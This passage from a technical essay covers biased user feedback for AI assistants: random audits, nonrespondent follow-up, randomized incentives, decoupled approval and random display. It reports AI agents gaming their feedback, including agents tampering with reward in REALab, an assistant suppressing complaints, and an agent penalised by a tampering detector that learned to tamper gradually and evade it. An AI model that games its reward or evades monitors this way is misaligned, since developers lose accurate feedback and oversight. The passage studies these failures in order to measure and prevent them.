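In the 1,000 conversations with the ordinary assistant, 8 users pressed thumbs-up, 10 pressed thumbs-down and 982 did nothing. Suppose the developer follows up 100 of the 982 at random and finds 81 satisfied. The estimate is then

(8 + 982 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 80.3%,

compared with 44% from the volunteered ratings alone and a true rate of 80%. From this, the developer can also calculate that about 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones had volunteered a rating.

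The typical error is about 3.9 points, and nearly all of it comes from the 100 follow-ups. A random audit of 100 conversations would have been about as accurate, because the 18 volunteers add so little. Houseman, in *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem*, notes that the method helps most when many people answer the cheap questionnaire and interviews cost much more.

*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) reports that about 28,000 nurses in California and 25,000 in Pennsylvania answered a survey by post, for response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers then followed up with 1,300 of the nurses who hadn't answered, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got replies from 91%.

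Among the Californians, men made up 6.0% of the original respondents and 10.6% of those in the follow-up. Combining the two samples cut the estimated error in the share of men from 3.4 points to 1.0. But both groups rated their hospitals at 2.18 on a four-point scale, so for that question the small follow-up only added noise, and the combined estimate had more than four times the error of the original. The researchers could not have known this without the follow-up, and the nurses' sex and race would have been a poor guide to whether their opinions differed.

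Random selection also keeps staff from chasing the people who are easiest to get answers from. In *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, a US Census Bureau study, Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018) describe how analysts may go after "quick wins", meaning reluctant people who resemble those who have already answered. They also warn that the extra sampling error can cancel out the reduction in bias.

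### Randomising the request

An assistant that asks for ratings itself can learn to ask just after the user says thank you. A separate program could instead decide at random whether to ask, when to ask and what to offer in return. This randomization can also show whether users' silence is related to what they think of the assistant, without anyone having to contact those who don't respond.

Suppose the developer offers a small payment for a rating in a random half of 2,000 conversations. In the unpaid half, 8 users press thumbs-up and 10 press thumbs-down, as before. Payment raises the response rate of satisfied users from 1% to 11% and that of dissatisfied users from 5% to 15%, so users in the paid half give 88 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Approval is 44% without payment and 75% with it. Random assignment made the two groups similar, so unless payment changed users' opinions, the gap means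 that willingness to respond is related to satisfaction.

The developer can also work out that 80% of the extra raters approved, since payment brought in 80 more thumbs-up and 20 more thumbs-down. This matches the true approval rate only because payment attracted the same share of satisfied users as of dissatisfied users.

If payment had instead multiplied both response rates by the same factor, approval would have been 44% in both halves. A difference in approval between the halves is evidence of informative silence, but finding no difference doesn't rule it out.

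*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment, run in Norway in spring 2020, shortly after the first COVID-19 lockdown. The national statistics office drew a random sample of adults and gave them different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The office could link everyone in the sample to government records, so the researchers also had reliable data on people who never answered.

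| | No payment | 1% or 5% chance | 7% or 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 45.7% | 47.5% | 51.6% |

In the unpaid group, 7.5% of those who answered had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown, compared with 10.4% in the group with the best chance of winning. Among people who took part only because of the better odds, Dutz and colleagues estimate that 32% had applied. False answers don't explain the difference, since 98% of answers to this question matched the records.

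The payments raised the response rate but made the survey less representative in some ways. According to the records, people who answered without payment had earned 18% more before the lockdown than the population as a whole. Those who were paid the most to answer had earned 30% more. Weighting by age, sex, education and immigration status left substantial bias and sometimes increased it.

Reminders changed the mix of respondents in the opposite direction from payments. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. An assistant probably has both kinds of silent user. Payment might persuade someone who sees the thumbs buttons but doesn't use them, while a more prominent button might reach someone who hasn't noticed them. The developer should therefore vary both payment and prominence, and not assume that people who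 respond to one are typical of all silent users.

Random variation is useful only if it changes how many people respond. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) analyses a survey that randomly varied an advance postcard, the survey's title, the position of the political questions and whether a cash gift was visible. Together these had no detectable effect on response (*p* = 0.418), so the researchers couldn't use them to correct the results. Incentives and reminders that do affect response can supply the variation that Heckman's selection model needs, as in the survey of researchers in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023).

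### Asking about a different action

Another design leaves the agent able to influence its feedback but removes the reward for doing so. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe an algorithm in which the supervisor judges an action other than the one the agent took. At each step:

1. The agent observes the situation.
2. It draws an action *a* from its policy and carries it out.
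3. It independently draws another action *k* from the same policy and asks the supervisor how good *k* would be in that situation.
4. The training program receives a score for *k*, which the effects of *a* may have distorted.
5. The program makes *k* more or less likely according to the score.

Let *δ*(*k*) be the supervisor's true score and *c*(*a*) the amount that the agent's action adds to it. The average update is

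mean[(*δ*(*k*) + *c*(*a*)) ∇ log π(*k*)] = mean[*δ*(*k*) ∇ log π(*k*)] + mean[*c*(*a*)] × mean[∇ log π(*k*)].

The last factor is zero for the same reason that a constant baseline has no effect on the average update, so the distortion cancels out. In ordinary training, *a* and *k* are the same action, so the average doesn't split into these factors, and actions that inflate their own scores become more common.

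Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithm in REALab, the simulated world where movable blocks store the agent's feedback. Kumar and colleagues intended REALab as a check that researchers could run on a new kind of agent before using it where tampering matters. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 points was behind a door that the agent could unlock. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to collect the small ones first.

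| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with decoupled approval tampered no more often than one that had nothing to gain from it. But most of the improvement came from using approval as feedback, before decoupling was added. The supervisor's approval already takes an action's later consequences into account, so the agent looks only one step ahead and has no reason to seek out blocks to move. With a different learning method, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Each figure is the average of two training runs. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and it gave feedback over roughly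 100 million steps, far more than people could provide.

The experiments cover distorted feedback, not missing feedback. The same algebra suggests what would happen if the agent's action changed the chance *p*(*a*) that the supervisor answers. As long as that chance doesn't depend on *k*, the average update becomes

mean[*p*(*a*)] × mean[*δ*(*k*) ∇ log π(*k*)].

The update is smaller but points in the right direction, so the agent gains nothing by discouraging the supervisor from giving a rating. But if supervisors tend to skip rating actions they dislike, the chance of a rating depends on *k*, and the incentive to avoid bad ratings returns.

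Decoupling would also be awkward in conversation. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula would receive one formula and have to rate another they hadn't tried. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements may be harder. Their proof also requires the distortion to be the same for every action the supervisor might be asked about. If an assistant keeps praising short answers until the user prefers them, the scores of short answers in particular rise, and decoupling doesn't cancel that.

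### Showing things the model would not have chosen

People can't react to what a system never shows them. Pinterest had this problem with Related Pins, which recommends images and links similar to the one a user is viewing. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) reports that the first model trained to rank these recommendations increased how often users saved and clicked them by over 30%. Months later, the engineers trained a new model with the same inputs on more recent data, but it performed no better than the old one. They suspected this was because the recent data covered only items the old model had ranked highly.

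Pinterest then set aside a small percentage of requests for which it showed a random selection of candidates in random order. Because these recommendations were worse, each user saw them on only a small random share of requests. Models trained on this data performed better than those trained on the ordinary logs, even though there was much less of it. Liu and colleagues don't give the size of the improvement or the exact share of traffic, but their result is evidence from a large commercial product that a small random sample can be more useful than a large selected one.

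Cursor could do something similar with Tab by showing its best suggestion in a small random share of the cases where it would have shown nothing. Tab would then get feedback on suggestions it had wrongly judged not worth showing. An assistant could likewise decide at random whether to ask a clarifying question when either choice is reasonable. A developer shouldn't randomise actions such as deleting files or migrating a database, where one bad choice can do serious damage. Even when display is random, users still choose whether to respond, as Pinterest's users chose what to save.

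### What each design leaves open

| Design | What the agent can no longer control | What it can still affect | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every episode | Which episodes enter the score | Users' reactions, where nothing else shows the result | Finding a result for each episode | Medical trials; Cursor's repair in a live product |
| Random audits | Which interactions the developer asks about | Whether people reply, and what they think | Paying for ratings; random error | Sampling theory |
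| Follow-up of silent users | Which silent users the developer asks | Whether they reply, and what they think | Reaching reluctant people | Surveys of nurses and businesses |
| Random prompts or payments | When and how the developer asks | Who accepts | Payments; fails if response hardly changes | Norwegian survey |
| Decoupled approval | Whether an action can inflate its own score | Opinions about particular kinds of action | Judging actions that nobody took | Simulation |
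| Random display | Which options people get to see | Whether they react | Worse results for some users | Pinterest's recommender system |

A small random audit is probably the best starting point for most developers, because it measures the effect of selection without anyone having to guess the cause. Counting every episode is easier for coding and similar work, where a program can check the result.

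### Warning signs

Audits are slow, so a developer also needs signs that appear sooner. Useful ones include:

- Thumbs-up and thumbs-down per 1,000 conversations for each version. The approval rate alone can't show whether praise rose or complaints fell.
- How often the agent asks questions, refuses, gives up, makes invalid calls or says goodbye. Cursor caught Composer's avoidance with a count of this kind.
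- How evenly different groups of users respond.
- The gap between audited and volunteered approval. If volunteered approval rises while audited approval stays the same, as it would with the apologetic assistant, the change probably lies in who responds.

Survey statisticians summarise how evenly groups respond with a representativeness indicator, or R-indicator:

*R* = 1 − 2*S*,

where *S* is the standard deviation of the estimated response propensities. A value of 1 means that everyone is equally likely to respond. When feedback is rare, the indicator is close to 1 even if the imbalance is large. In the earlier example of equal numbers of new and experienced users, who responded at 1% and 3%, *S* is 0.01 and *R* is 0.98, which looks excellent.

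Dividing *S* by the average response rate is more informative. Here it gives 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. By the covariance formula, the bias can't exceed this number times the standard deviation of the ratings, so it is at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 points. The actual bias was 5 points. But the developer can estimate propensities only from recorded traits, so if satisfied and dissatisfied users look alike in the log, both measures will suggest perfect balance, however large the bias.

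Developers should be careful about training on these signs. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent that it hadn't seen before. When they penalised a new agent for setting off the detector, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. Similarly, penalising a chatbot for goodbyes could teach it to write "take care" instead. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system.

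### When audited people decline

People picked for an audit may ignore it, so worst-case bounds are useful here too. If 90 of 100 people reply and 72 of them are satisfied, satisfaction among all 100 is between 72% and 82%.

The agent may also affect who replies to an audit. Suppose 80 users are satisfied and 20 are not. If all the satisfied users reply but the agent's apologies lead half of the dissatisfied ones not to, measured satisfaction is 80 out of 90, or 89%, instead of 80%. The developer should therefore compare the audit's reply rate across versions and report the range as well as the average.

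Concentrating effort on fewer people usually helps. If 90 of 100 people reply, the missing answers leave a range 10 points wide, before allowing for chance, while if 500 of 5,000 reply, the range is 90 points wide. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how Statistics Canada tried a version of this in its Canadian Social Survey. The agency telephoned a random 75% of nonrespondents in one round and a random 50% in another, and sent the rest only letters, emails and texts.

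Mather and colleagues then simulated the method with response rates similar to the survey's. With suitable weights, the bias didn't grow noticeably as the share of people telephoned fell. But even with calls, only about 56% of people responded on average, and the weights couldn't remove bias caused by unrecorded traits of people who never responded. A developer faces the same limit, though payment and a single short question might bring the reply rate closer to the 91% in the nurses' follow-up.

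### Users and outside raters

Paid raters can judge every conversation in an audit, including those that users didn't rate. But they may judge something different from what users judge, as the annotators for the recipe and DIY assistant often did. An outside expert might notice that the formula for March sales leaves out the 31st, but only the user knows whether the total should include returns.

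A developer can combine ratings from outside raters and users. Suppose outside raters approve of 70% of 2,000 randomly chosen conversations. The developer also asks the users in a random 200 of these, and 80% say they are satisfied, while the outside raters approved of 71% of the same 200. Adding the 9-point difference to 70% gives an estimate of 79% user satisfaction. This estimate uses all 2,000 conversations but needs replies from only 200 users. The developer should still report correctness separately, since a user may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

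The sample has to cover the right conversations as well, including new users' exploratory requests, as Apple's researchers advised.

### How often to ask

Constant requests would annoy people, and some might leave or start clicking at random, but a large product can be audited without asking any one person often. If an assistant has a million conversations a day and the developer audits 400 of them, someone who has five conversations a day gets a request about once every 500 days.

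With only 10,000 conversations a day, the same person would get a request every five days. The developer could spread the 400 audits over a month, so that the person gets a request about every 150 days, but detecting a change would then take a month instead of a day. The developer could also limit the number of requests per person. This makes heavy users' conversations less likely to enter the audit, so the developer has to record each conversation's actual chance of selection and weight the ratings to correct for the differences.
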